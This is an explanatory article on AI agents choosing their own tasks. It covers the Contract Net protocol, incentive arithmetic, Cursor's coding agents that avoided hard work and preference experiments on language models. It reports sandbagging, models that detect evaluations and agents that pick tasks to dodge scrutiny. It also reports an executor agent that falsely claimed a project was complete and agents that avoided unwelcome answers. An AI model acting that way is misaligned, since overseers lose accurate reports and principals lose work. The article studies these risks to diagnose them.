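# Task self-selection by AI agents and the risk of strategic cherry-picking

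## How AI agents come to choose their own tasks, and what counts as cherry-picking

Task self-selection is any arrangement in which AI agents, rather than a manager, decide which agent does which task. AI agents are programs built around a large language model that work through many steps on their own, reading files, running commands, writing code and sending each other messages. When several agents share a project, designers often leave part of the task assignment to them, because a central planner easily becomes a bottleneck. However, an agent that picks one task from a list of twenty also passes over nineteen, and if every agent passes over the same few, those tasks don't get done. The principal, meaning the person or system that wants the work, may find out late, since everything the agents did finish looks fine.

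An agent is cherry-picking when it chooses tasks to suit its own score, pay or preferences and, as a result, leaves valuable work undone or poorly assigned. An agent that takes only easy tasks does no harm if others in its group readily take the hard ones, and it may be doing what it should.

### Assignment, self-claiming and bidding

When tasks are assigned, one agent, usually called the orchestrator or lead, divides the work and hands out the pieces. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. In its example of automated code review, the orchestrator sends security, test coverage, style and architecture checks to four separate subagents, then merges their answers. Everything the subagents learn has to go through the orchestrator, and details get lost along the way. But a subagent has no list of tasks to pick from,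 so it can only accept the task it is given, refuse it or do it badly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that a tendency to please and to follow instructions may make agents reluctant to reject requests they should question.

Self-claiming means taking an open task from a shared list without stating a price. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a team feature in the company's coding tool, describes both self-claiming and assignment. Either the lead assigns each task to a teammate, or a teammate that has finished a task takes the next one that is unassigned and unblocked. A task is blocked until the tasks it depends on are finished. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task. An agent that follows the rule of taking the next available task has very little choice.

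Other set-ups leave much more of the choice to the agent. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, over nearly 2,000 sessions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control system forced the second to choose again. There was no orchestrator, so each agent chose its own task, in most cases what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. The most obvious problem is not necessarily the easiest, and the team did produce a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. But Carlini instructed particular agents to merge duplicate code, write documentation and criticise the overall design.

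The third arrangement is bidding. An agent offers to do a task by stating a price, a confidence level or a plan, and an allocation rule compares its offer with the others.

### The Contract Net

The idea of bidding for tasks entered AI largely through *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which set out rules for computers that share work without a central controller. Smith called each computer a node. A node with a task to hand out is that task's manager, and the node that takes it on is the contractor. The same node can be the manager for one task and the contractor for another. Smith's worked example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. One exchange in it runs as follows.

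1. *Announcement.* Node 25 needs sensor data and broadcasts the fact. Its message gives a short description of the task and its own position, a condition of eligibility (the bidder must have a sensor and lie in area A), a list of what a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has heard, in this case by distance to the manager, and bids on the nearest just before the deadline. Node 42 replies with its position and its three sensors.
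3. *Award.* The manager compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from two of the three. Bids are binding, so node 42 cannot back out.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends back its results, in instalments or all at once, and the manager can end the contract early.

No money changes hands, but each side chooses by its own standard. The manager selects sensor nodes that provide good coverage, while the nodes choose a nearby manager to make communication easier. Smith considered this ability to reconcile different points of view one of the protocol's advantages.

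Smith also recognized that an announcement might draw no bids, because every node is busy, no node is capable, or some node is idle and eligible but ranks the task too low. The protocol therefore lets a manager demand an immediate answer, and a node can reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it gave the task a low ranking. The protocol has no payments, so the manager cannot attract bids by offering more. If all the replies are "low ranking", it can either do the task itself or wait and announce it again, since the nodes may soon run out of tasks they rank higher.

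All of this depends on nodes answering honestly. Smith had little reason to doubt that they would, since the system's designers also wrote the procedures nodes used to rank tasks. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, made the assumption explicit. They asked how systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" could work as a team, and set aside how to enforce cooperation between parties whose aims might conflict. The assumption persisted in later work, and Wicke, Freelan and Luke (2015), in *Bounty Hunters and Multiagent Task Allocation*, observed that in much of the literature on task auctions, agents earn nothing for finishing a task and have unlimited money to bid with, so one has to presume they are altruistic.

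Engineers are still building on the Contract Net protocol. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) adds rounds to the single exchange of bid and award. After the first bids, the manager discloses more about reliability, and bidders may revise or withdraw. Feasibility checks, rather than a language model's stated confidence, decide the award. That precaution seems sensible, because a language model's skill is harder to describe in a bid than a list of sensors. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) make this point about the Contract Net in *COALESCE*. They say that such skills are often qualitative and that the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes it harder to judge a bid and to hold the bidder to it.

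### Four reasons to pass over a task

Smith's "low ranking" reply covers motives with very different consequences. An agent may be worse at the task than another agent, or it may expect to fail. It may dislike the task, meaning only that it consistently chooses other things when nothing else is at stake. Or it may want to hide something, such as an ability the task would reveal. In all four cases, the task list shows only an unclaimed item. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's coding agents avoided difficult tasks on a shared file, but the report alone does not show why.

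Leaving a task to a better-suited agent is specialisation, and it raises the value of the whole system. In a simulation by Wicke and colleagues, agents specialised in this way even though each pursued only its own reward. Four agents started at the corners of a grid and fetched balls that kept appearing in twenty regions between them. Each ball carried a bounty that rose until an agent fetched it. An agent valued a ball at its bounty, divided by the time the agent expected to need, times its chance of getting there before a rival, and it learned the time and the chance from experience. The total bounty on uncollected balls, which measures how much work is waiting and for how long, settled at about 3,408, against 6,140 when agents chose at random. Agents that knew the true travel times from the start reached 3,373, so the learners got nearly all the available benefit. When the experimenters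 removed one or two agents, the others adapted and covered for them. This response identifies specialisation as the motive, because a specialist passes over a task only while a better-suited agent is available to do it.

An agent that expects to fail leaves a task alone even when no other agent would do better. Raising the reward for success or removing the penalty for failure should make it more willing to take the task. Assigning it the task anyway and counting how often it succeeds shows whether its pessimism was justified. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models tend to be overconfident, so an agent's stated chance of success is weak evidence, and its record is better. Declining for this reason is not always a fault, because the principal should want the agent to decline if an attempt would cost more than it is likely to earn.

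An experimenter can test for dislike by holding difficulty, cost and reward equal and varying only the content of the tasks. An agent that still turns down the same kind of task, or gives up reward to avoid it, has a preference that the other explanations don't account for. If it is forced to do the task, it should perform about as well as on comparable work, though it may not.

Detecting concealment requires a different experiment, in which the task stays exactly the same while the experimenter changes the agent's beliefs about whether anyone will read the work, whether the result counts as a measure of its ability, or what its developers will do with the score. If the agent's choice changes with those beliefs, difficulty and taste cannot explain the change. This is strategic cherry-picking, meaning cherry-picking that depends on how the agent expects to be scored, watched or used, and that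 it may conceal. The test is the least dependable of the four because it works only if the agent believes what the experimenter tells it. Tomašev and colleagues cite findings that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises the test may choose well only because it is being tested.

It is easy to read the last two motives into an ordinary task log where neither is present. Self-interest under a flat rate of pay could explain much of the same behavior, so it is worth considering first.

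### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a list holds two tasks. The easy one costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.95. The hard one costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Both pay 5 on success and nothing on failure. Pay need not be money; it could be a score that training rewards, or simply credit for one finished item, and cost could be the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the agent uses up. The agent's expected profit is the probability of success times the pay, minus the cost:

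- easy task: 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75
- hard task: 0.5 × 5 − 4 = −1.5

No agent takes the hard task, because even one with nothing else to do would rather stay idle. Yet success is worth 20 to the principal, so an attempt would create 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 in expected value. The group forgoes that value even though no agent has misjudged a probability, disliked the work or hidden anything. With success worth 20, an attempt would have negative expected value if the chance of success were below 0.2, and leaving the task alone would then be correct.

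The agent breaks even on the hard task if the payment for success is 8, since 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0. The hard task becomes as attractive as the easy one if the payment is 15.5, since 0.5 × 15.5 − 4 = 3.75. If the easy tasks run out, the principal needs to offer only slightly more than 8. While easy tasks remain, it has to offer more than 15.5. At 15.5, the principal keeps an expected 0.5 × (20 − 15.5) = 2.25.

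Raising the pay for every task does not help. At a flat rate of 8, the hard task breaks even but the easy one yields 6.6, so the gap between them has grown from 5.25 to 6.6. In general, the gap is 0.45 times the flat rate, plus 3, so raising the rate strengthens the incentive to choose easy work. A shared task list that counts each finished item as one also rewards tasks at a flat rate.

Flat rates also lead specialists to choose the wrong tasks. Suppose a second agent succeeds on the hard task nine times in ten and is otherwise identical to the first. At a pay of 5, it would earn 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 on the hard task and 3.75 on the easy one, so it too takes the easy one and its skill goes unused. If the hard task pays 10 instead, the specialist expects 5 from it and switches, while the first agent expects only 1 and stays with the easy task. Any pay for the hard task between about 8.6 and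 15.5 produces this split. But the principal has to know enough to set the price, and the agents, who know more, have a reason to ask for too much. Truthful auctions are an attempt to solve this problem.

### Hidden knowledge, hidden effort and sandbagging

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that designers of AI systems should adopt economists' terms and remedies for the problems that can arise when an agent knows more than its principal.

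Adverse selection is a loss that arises when, before a deal, agents know something about themselves or the task that the principal does not. In the standard example, sellers of used cars know whether their cars are sound but buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that too low and leave the market, which lowers the average quality. The same thing can happen when every task on a list pays the same. Agents who can tell the hard tasks from the easy ones take the easy ones, and the tasks that remain are disproportionately hard, even if the principal could not have told them apart at the start. Cherry-picking is mostly adverse selection, because the damage comes from what agents know before they commit.

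Moral hazard is a loss that arises because the principal cannot see how well the agent works after they make a deal. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold miner whose employer can see the gold but not the miner's effort. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold and otherwise finds $500; for a miner who idles, the odds are reversed. On a fixed wage, the miner idles and the employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points to a similar problem with AI agents that charge by the amount of computation they use, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies teams in which one agent does the work of looking something up but the next agent gets most of the benefit.

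Fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. Suppose the principal wants the hard task attempted, so it refunds the agent's cost of 4 whatever happens and still pays 5 for success. An honest attempt now earns the agent 2.5 on average. But if the principal cannot see the effort, the agent can claim the task, do nothing and keep the 4. That is more than it would get from an honest attempt or from the easy task, which brings 3.75, so agents will claim the hard task and leave it undone.

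Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a task or test. A model is sandbagging if it can solve a set of chemistry problems but answers some wrongly because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. Tomašev and colleagues hold that most present-day agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but they cite controlled experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed on evaluations. Unlike the idle miner, who wants to save effort, a sandbagger wants the poor result itself or what follows from it. A sandbagger also takes the task and leaves a bad answer that somebody can examine, whereas a cherry-picking agent never claims the task and so leaves no answer. Bidding allows a case between sandbagging and cherry-picking. An agent that could do the hard task nine times in ten can report a confidence of one in two and lose the award to a weaker rival, and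 its loss will look fair in the record.

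## Cursor's coding agents that avoided difficult tasks

In the winter of 2025–26, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to get hundreds of coding agents to work on one project without supervision. Its engineer Wilson Lin described these attempts in January 2026. In an early version, agents of equal status chose their own work and avoided the difficult parts.

### Equal agents and a shared file

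Lin's first multi-agent design had no manager. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose and claimed its next task, and updated the task's status. A lock let only one agent at a time change the file. Agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it, some failed while holding it, and some wrote to the file without taking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

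Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which uses no locks because it assumes collisions are rare. Any agent can read the file at any time, but an agent's write fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. For example, if agents A and B both see that task 12 is open and A writes its name beside it first, B's write fails. B then rereads the file, sees A's name and picks another task. Lin found this simpler and more robust than locking.

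But the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took on a hard problem or built a feature from end to end, and the code kept changing for long periods without the project making progress. Lin describes this in four sentences and doesn't say how many tasks the agents passed over, what counted as difficult, or what a typical safe change looked like.

### Planners, workers and a judge

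Cursor gave the agents separate roles instead of equal status. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers pick up a task, stay with it until they finish, and ignore the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin says this solved most of the coordination problems.

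Separating planners from workers could plausibly also reduce avoidance. An agent that chooses its own tasks also chooses their size, and in a large codebase it can always find another small one. A worker receives a task whose size a planner has already set. The planner doesn't write the code, so a hard task is no more work for it than an easy one, and it can split a hard problem into pieces that a worker can manage. Workers may also have few tasks to choose from. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser that Cursor's agents built, reproduces a status screen from one run that shows 111 tasks under way, 232 done and none waiting.

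A planner can also avoid hard work by never putting it on the task list. Something close to this happened in a later version of Cursor's system, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor had merged planning and supervision into a single agent, the executor. It sometimes refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, did work it should have delegated, and claimed the project was complete when it wasn't. The executor had sole charge of the project, so it had no peers to leave the hard parts to. Lin attributes its behavior to having too many jobs at once. In the final design, the top planner owns the whole goal and does no coding, and each sub-planner owns one part of the goal.

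The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Cursor told planners to "generate many tasks", they produced only a few, which Lin calls a conservative default. When it asked for 20 to 100 tasks, they were much more ambitious.

Cursor's main demonstration of the new design was a web browser, for which the agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. They also moved Cursor's own codebase from one interface framework to another over three weeks, and one long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster. But in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) checked the browser's last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. A week later, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, in a demonstration for Willison. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents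 powered by OpenAI*, quotes a Cursor engineer who would not yet replace Chrome with it. Lin explains that Cursor deliberately tolerated small errors because, when it required every commit to be perfect, agents left their own tasks to work on the same fix.

The browser is therefore weak evidence that the new structure led agents to finish the hard parts. One of those parts is running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. JavaScript was switched off at the time of the interview because an agent had put it behind an optional setting while work on the engine continued. Another agent added an existing JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for the one other agents were writing, and noted that the project should remove the existing engine later. Both decisions postponed hard work, though a sensible engineer might have made them too.

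A project with the chip maker NVIDIA gives better evidence that a planner can get agents to attempt every task on a list. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues gave the system 235 problems. Each problem was to write a faster version of a small program that runs on graphics chips. A planner distributed the problems among the workers and rebalanced them as results came in. The system produced solutions to all 235 and beat the baseline on 149. However, no second group of agents chose freely from the same problems, so nobody knows how many they would have skipped.

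### Taking the next task in line

Claude Code's rule that a teammate takes the next available task gives agents less opportunity to avoid hard ones. Suppose a list has twenty tasks and the seventh is hard. Under this rule, an agent takes it as soon as the first six are taken. If agents could choose any task, they could leave it until last, or indefinitely if new easy tasks arrived as fast as they finished the old ones.

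A fixed order ignores which agent is good at what, so it loses the specialisation that helped the ball-fetching agents in the simulation by Wicke and colleagues. Some order may be worth that loss with language models. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a 2026 paper on self-organizing agents, reports a quality score of 0.503 when agents had almost complete freedom, and 0.724 in a pilot of a sequential protocol that limited their freedom. The score measures the overall quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether the freer agents skipped hard tasks.

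An agent that has to take the hard task can still do it badly or give up. Anthropic warns that teammates may stop after an error instead of recovering, and that the lead agent may decide the team is finished while tasks remain open. Users can add a check that runs when an agent marks a task complete and sends the task back if the check fails. Claude Code enforces the file locks and the dependencies between tasks, but taking tasks in order seems to depend on the teammates following instructions.

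Many current teams may not use the list. According to Anthropic's page on task tracking, Claude Code now provides the list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, and users of newer models have to switch them on. Teammates without these tools coordinate by sending messages, so they regain much of the freedom that an ordered list removes.

### Sixteen agents and a test suite

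The team of Claude agents that wrote a C compiler is the most useful comparison, because it had about as little hierarchy as Cursor's first design. Carlini doesn't report that these agents avoided hard work, and the worst failure he describes was the opposite of avoidance.

For most of the project, each agent picked a different failing test from the test suites and worked on it. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. This division of work failed when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because compiling it was effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

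Carlini divided the problem by writing a test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the bug was in how Claude's compiler had handled its share of the files. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files, and eventually Claude's compiler could compile every file.

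The agents never finished one hard component. To start up on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version was over 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The model had tried and failed to do it, though in a log this would look like avoidance. Carlini also tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining limitations, but didn't fully succeed.

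The two projects differed in how long the easy work lasted. A test suite is finite, so agents that always take the most obvious failing test will eventually have only hard ones left. Cursor's agents had no such list, and small improvements to a large codebase never run out. Carlini had also told his agents to keep going until the result was perfect, and his program started a new session whenever one ended. None of this required a manager, which suggests that a flat structure alone doesn't make agents avoid hard tasks.

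### What could explain the avoidance

Lin gives two accounts of the cause. In January he wrote that without a hierarchy the agents became "risk-averse". In the later post he wrote that they "avoided contention and conflict". The two could overlap, but an agent avoiding conflict should take a hard task if no other agent is working on the same files, while a risk-averse agent should avoid it even when working alone.

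Collisions between agents are a serious candidate explanation for why the agents appeared to avoid difficult tasks. If a change has a 90% chance of getting through each ten minutes without another agent altering the same code, a ten-minute fix survives 90% of the time, but a five-hour rewrite, which spans thirty such intervals, survives only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Worker agents also handle collisions badly, and Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that they usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. In one run of Cursor's older planner-and-worker system, the agents produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file. Under those conditions, the finished code will contain mostly small changes even if the agents attempted larger ones.

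Coordination can fail badly even when agents don't choose their tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, a 2026 study of coding agents, gave each agent its own requirement and had them work on the same code in parallel. Even with access to the correct tests, they succeeded together only 38% of the time. With open-weight models, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 96% for a single agent.

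Cursor based its redesign on the explanation that no agent took ownership of the hard tasks. On a flat team, every agent can leave it to the others to break up a large problem and see it through. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can take responsibility for the outcome without a manager. Two or four agents claim subtasks from a queue that any of them can add to. Each agent can hold only one unfinished claim and must submit its own complete solution, so an agent that leaves the hard part to others gains nothing unless another agent does it.

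On ten long terminal tasks, two such agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reached 93% accuracy in 65 minutes, while Claude Code with a lead and subagents reached 80% in 139 minutes. The sample is small and the experiment didn't count avoided subtasks, but agents that skipped the hard parts could hardly have scored so well. When Mao and colleagues hid who owned what, the agents claimed overlapping work, and two agents became slower than one.

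Ownership can't fully explain the avoidance, though, because Cursor's executor owned everything and still created only a few narrow tasks. Its behavior is consistent with the agents having too much to keep track of. A language model can hold only so much text in its context, and an agent in the flat design had to follow the project, the other agents and its own code at once. When Lin first asked a single agent to build the browser, it lost track of its work, got stuck on complex details and declared success far too early. Perhaps the hard tasks were beyond agents working that way. Lin now suspects that the system scales mainly because it keeps code out of the planners' context and plans out of the workers'.

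Some of the caution may come from training. Lin writes that agents have learned, from working in existing codebases alongside humans, not to touch core code even when it needs to change. To counter this, Cursor lets an agent make a core change it thinks worthwhile, even if that breaks dependent code, and leave a comment explaining its reasons to the agents that have to repair the damage. Prompts could also make agents cautious, and Lin says they matter more than either the model or the surrounding software. He doesn't quote the prompt that the equal agents received, so it's unclear whether it encouraged caution or whether Cursor ever told them to take the hard tasks first.

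Of the possible explanations, strategic cherry-picking has the least support. Lin's posts don't indicate that the agents chose tasks based on who would check the work or how anyone would score it. Cursor logged every message and command, so its logs may contain evidence either way, but Lin doesn't quote any agent explaining why it passed over a task. Collisions and missing ownership, perhaps made worse by overloaded context, seem enough to explain what he describes.

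Cursor's changes can't separate these causes, because the redesign introduced planners, a judge and fresh starts together. Its later comparison of an old and a new system can't either, since both used planners and workers. A better test would give the same list of tasks, graded in advance by how often a single agent completes them, to several teams running the same model with the same prompt. One team would choose tasks freely and another would take them in order. A third would choose freely while each agent worked on a private copy of the code, to remove the collisions. If the third team still left the hard tasks until last, and its agents could do them when assigned, it would be worth varying what the agents believe about how their work will be scored.

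## Experiments on which tasks language models pick

Cursor's agents made small, safe changes, but they also kept colliding with each other, so nobody knows what they would have picked otherwise. An experimenter can remove the collisions by offering one model two tasks at a time. If the model must then do the task it picks, the disposition that researchers infer from its choices is called a revealed preference. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything about the work.

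*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind on 20 models from ten providers. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Three forced choices

One experiment tested whether tedium affects which task a model picks. A model saw a short and a long version of the same task, picked one and completed it. The dull tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, putting words in alphabetical order and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were solving crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors and inventing joke expansions of acronyms such as NASA. The long version always had twice as many items as the short one. The pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160, except for metaphors, which take more words and so ranged from 1 and 2 to 16 and 32. Each model made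 900 choices. The creative tasks serve as the control, since a model that only favored shorter outputs would pick the short version of every task.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed models pairs of questions and had them answer the one they preferred. They took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model compose questions that would call for similar essays. Each model saw 900 pairs, and the two questions in a pair always came from different categories.

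The experiment on paid work used GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations. The experimenters kept 180 tasks, 20 from each of nine sectors, and gave each model 720 pairs of tasks. For each pair, the model named its choice and started work, and the experimenters cut it off after 300 tokens to save money. The model didn't know about the cut-off, so it had to choose as if it would do the whole task.

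### From choices to scores

To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model. This gives every item a score, such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one item beats the other, and it picks the scores that best fit all the observed choices. They report the scores in Elo points, the unit chess players use for ratings. If task A scores higher than task B by some gap, the chance that the model picks A is

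1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A gap of zero gives 50%, 200 points give 76%, 400 give 91% and 600 give 97%.

A model may also favor whichever option comes first or last. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and added a constant to the score gap for the option in first place, to keep this bias from distorting the scores. On the work tasks, the constant for Llama 3.3 70B was 964 points, which means that between two equally attractive tasks it would choose the first 257 times for every time it chose the second. Models that never reason before answering had an average bias of 417 points on these tasks, equivalent to choosing the favored position about 92% of the time. For models that always or sometimes reason, the average was 101 points, or about 64%.

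The correction is right for measuring preferences, but it removes an effect of list order that could matter on a real task list. An agent that habitually takes the first task it reads will neglect the tasks at the bottom, whatever they are, and someone who looks only at the unclaimed tasks might conclude that the agent dislikes them.

### Tedious work

Most models chose the short version more often for dull tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. Wang and colleagues measured this gap for each model and compared it with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never reason, which could be due to chance.

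The correlation of 0.83 comes from only nine models and depends on the capability index used. With other measures of capability, the correlation for the reasoning models ranged from 0.50 to 0.90, and the highest value is based on only six of them. The direction of the correlation seems fairly reliable, but its strength is much less certain. The more capable reasoning models take less of the dull work and more of the creative work, a pattern that an aversion to length can't explain.

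The risk of mistakes might explain why models avoid the dull tasks, since only those have right answers. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time will get a list of 80 entirely right about 45% of the time and a list of 160 only 20% of the time, so avoiding any error favors the short list. The choice would then reflect a low expectation of success rather than dislike of the task. This explanation fits the trend with capability poorly, because stronger models should make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at predicting them. Grading the short and long lists and rewarding each correct item separately would help to test it.

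There is some sign of the same aversion outside the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, notes that it sometimes avoided training tasks that required a lot of manual counting or similar repetitive effort. Anthropic didn't consider this a major welfare problem but intends to monitor it, since people often use Claude for such work.

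### Unwelcome answers

Leisure questions were the favorite category of nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models avoided ethical judgments and requests to recommend a product or service. A model's favorite and least favorite categories were typically over 600 points apart.

Wang and colleagues then looked at what made individual questions attractive. They had models label 514 questions on 15 features and used a second Bradley-Terry fit to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The percentages below give four of these effects as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise matching question without it.

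| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The third row is the most relevant to teams of agents. Wang and colleagues call their finding covert sycophancy because the model picks another question instead of telling people what they want to hear. An agent that did the same with a shared task list might leave others to review a colleague's weak design or tell the client that the plan won't work. A reviewer who checked its finished work for flattery would find none.

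I would put less weight on the exact number.

The models agreed only moderately on how to label this feature, and the 15 features do not include the question's category. Ethical judgments, which every model avoided, probably often have unwelcome answers, so part of the 310 points could reflect a tendency to avoid judging people's conduct.

### How far models share their tastes

Whether another agent will take a task that one agent dislikes depends on how similar their preferences are. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the models' rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two models put everything in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. For a typical pair of models, the correlation was 0.79 across the ten categories of question, 0.53 across the nine sectors of work, and 0.46 across individual work tasks.

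Most models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest and ranked real estate, retail, and finance and insurance low. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for the low ranking of real estate. They point out that tasks from one sector may share much besides their subject, and that one of these other properties could be responsible.

Mixing models from several companies might therefore help with work tasks, as some models would take tasks that others leave. The gain may be limited among the stronger models, because they tended to agree with one another more than with the weaker ones. A team of copies of one model, like the sixteen agents that wrote the compiler, lacks this variety, and in an auction an aversion shared by all the copies would affect the price.

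More capable models also had more consistent preferences on the questions. They less often picked A over B, B over C and then C over A (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of these cycles). The same trend on work tasks largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias. If the trend is real, a capable agent will tend to pass over the same tasks each time, which at least makes the neglected work easier to predict.

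### Do newer models avoid difficult tasks?

A task can be tedious without being difficult, such as sorting 160 words. The tasks Claude Mythos 5 liked best included a difficult one, working out which graphs allow a particular kind of coloring. The features in Wang and colleagues' study include the expertise a question requires but not its difficulty, so the best evidence on difficulty comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

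In 2025, Anthropic graded a set of tasks as easy, medium or hard, gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of them, and had the model complete the one it preferred from each pair. Opus 4 showed a weak preference for easier tasks.

Newer models, by contrast, tend to prefer harder tasks. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested models' preferences among 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real requests to Claude. A language model rated each task's difficulty from 0 (a one-word lookup) to 10 (research). The correlation between difficulty and preference seemed to grow with capability across the Claude models, and it was highest for Mythos Preview.

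The difficult tasks in this set were usually also novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83), so the result doesn't quite establish a preference for difficulty itself. Anthropic interprets it as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. A follow-up supports this reading. Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, but the appeal fell sharply when Anthropic reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list.

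Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a more controlled test. Anthropic varied the difficulty within families of tasks while keeping the rest of the request fixed, then measured how often models chose each version over a fixed set of reference tasks. Mythos 5 had the strongest overall preference for difficulty, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. But every model's preference rose with difficulty only up to a point and then fell.

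Newer Claude models seem to prefer fairly hard tasks to easy ones, but to have less preference for the hardest tasks. They could dislike the hardest tasks or sensibly expect to fail at them, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, got a result that goes against the trend when it tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The model tended to report preferring complex and creative tasks but didn't choose them over simple and concrete ones. Eleos and Anthropic may have got different results because they used different versions and different tests. Among harmless tasks, the model's reports only weakly predicted its choices, so a manager can't learn which tasks an agent will avoid just by asking it.

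These findings make it less likely that a simple preference for easy work explains what happened at Cursor, but they don't rule it out. Anthropic tested only Claude models, while Cursor's browser agents ran on OpenAI models. A team of agents with Mythos 5's preferences and the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues found would leave the hardest problems and the long, dull jobs undone and compete for the interesting work that remained.

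### Harmful tasks and the option to leave

Harm has a larger and steadier effect than difficulty on which tasks models pick. In the June tests, Anthropic found that aversion to harm was the largest effect that held across models. Mythos 5's lowest-ranked tasks included covert sabotage, breaking into someone's accounts and organising a campaign of false reports, even though some of these would be easy to do.

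A choice between two tasks can't show whether a model would choose to do neither. Anthropic therefore gave Claude Opus 4 options such as doing nothing or ending the interaction, and set the average score of these options as zero. A score below zero means the model would generally choose to opt out rather than do the task. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below zero, compared with only 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact.

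The principal should usually want an agent to leave harmful tasks undone, so doing that isn't cherry-picking. But an agent that judges by appearances could also leave legitimate tasks undone indefinitely. For example, a security team may need somebody to attack its own server, which looks harmful.

Anthropic also let Opus 4 end conversations at any point. Another Claude model played 850 simulated users in 18 categories. Anthropic measured the share of conversations that Opus 4 ended before the seventh turn, which was about when it ended conversations with a copy of itself. Opus 4 most often ended conversations involving requests for harmful content, violations of privacy and sexual content. It was least likely to end those involving coding, legal advice and explanations of concepts.

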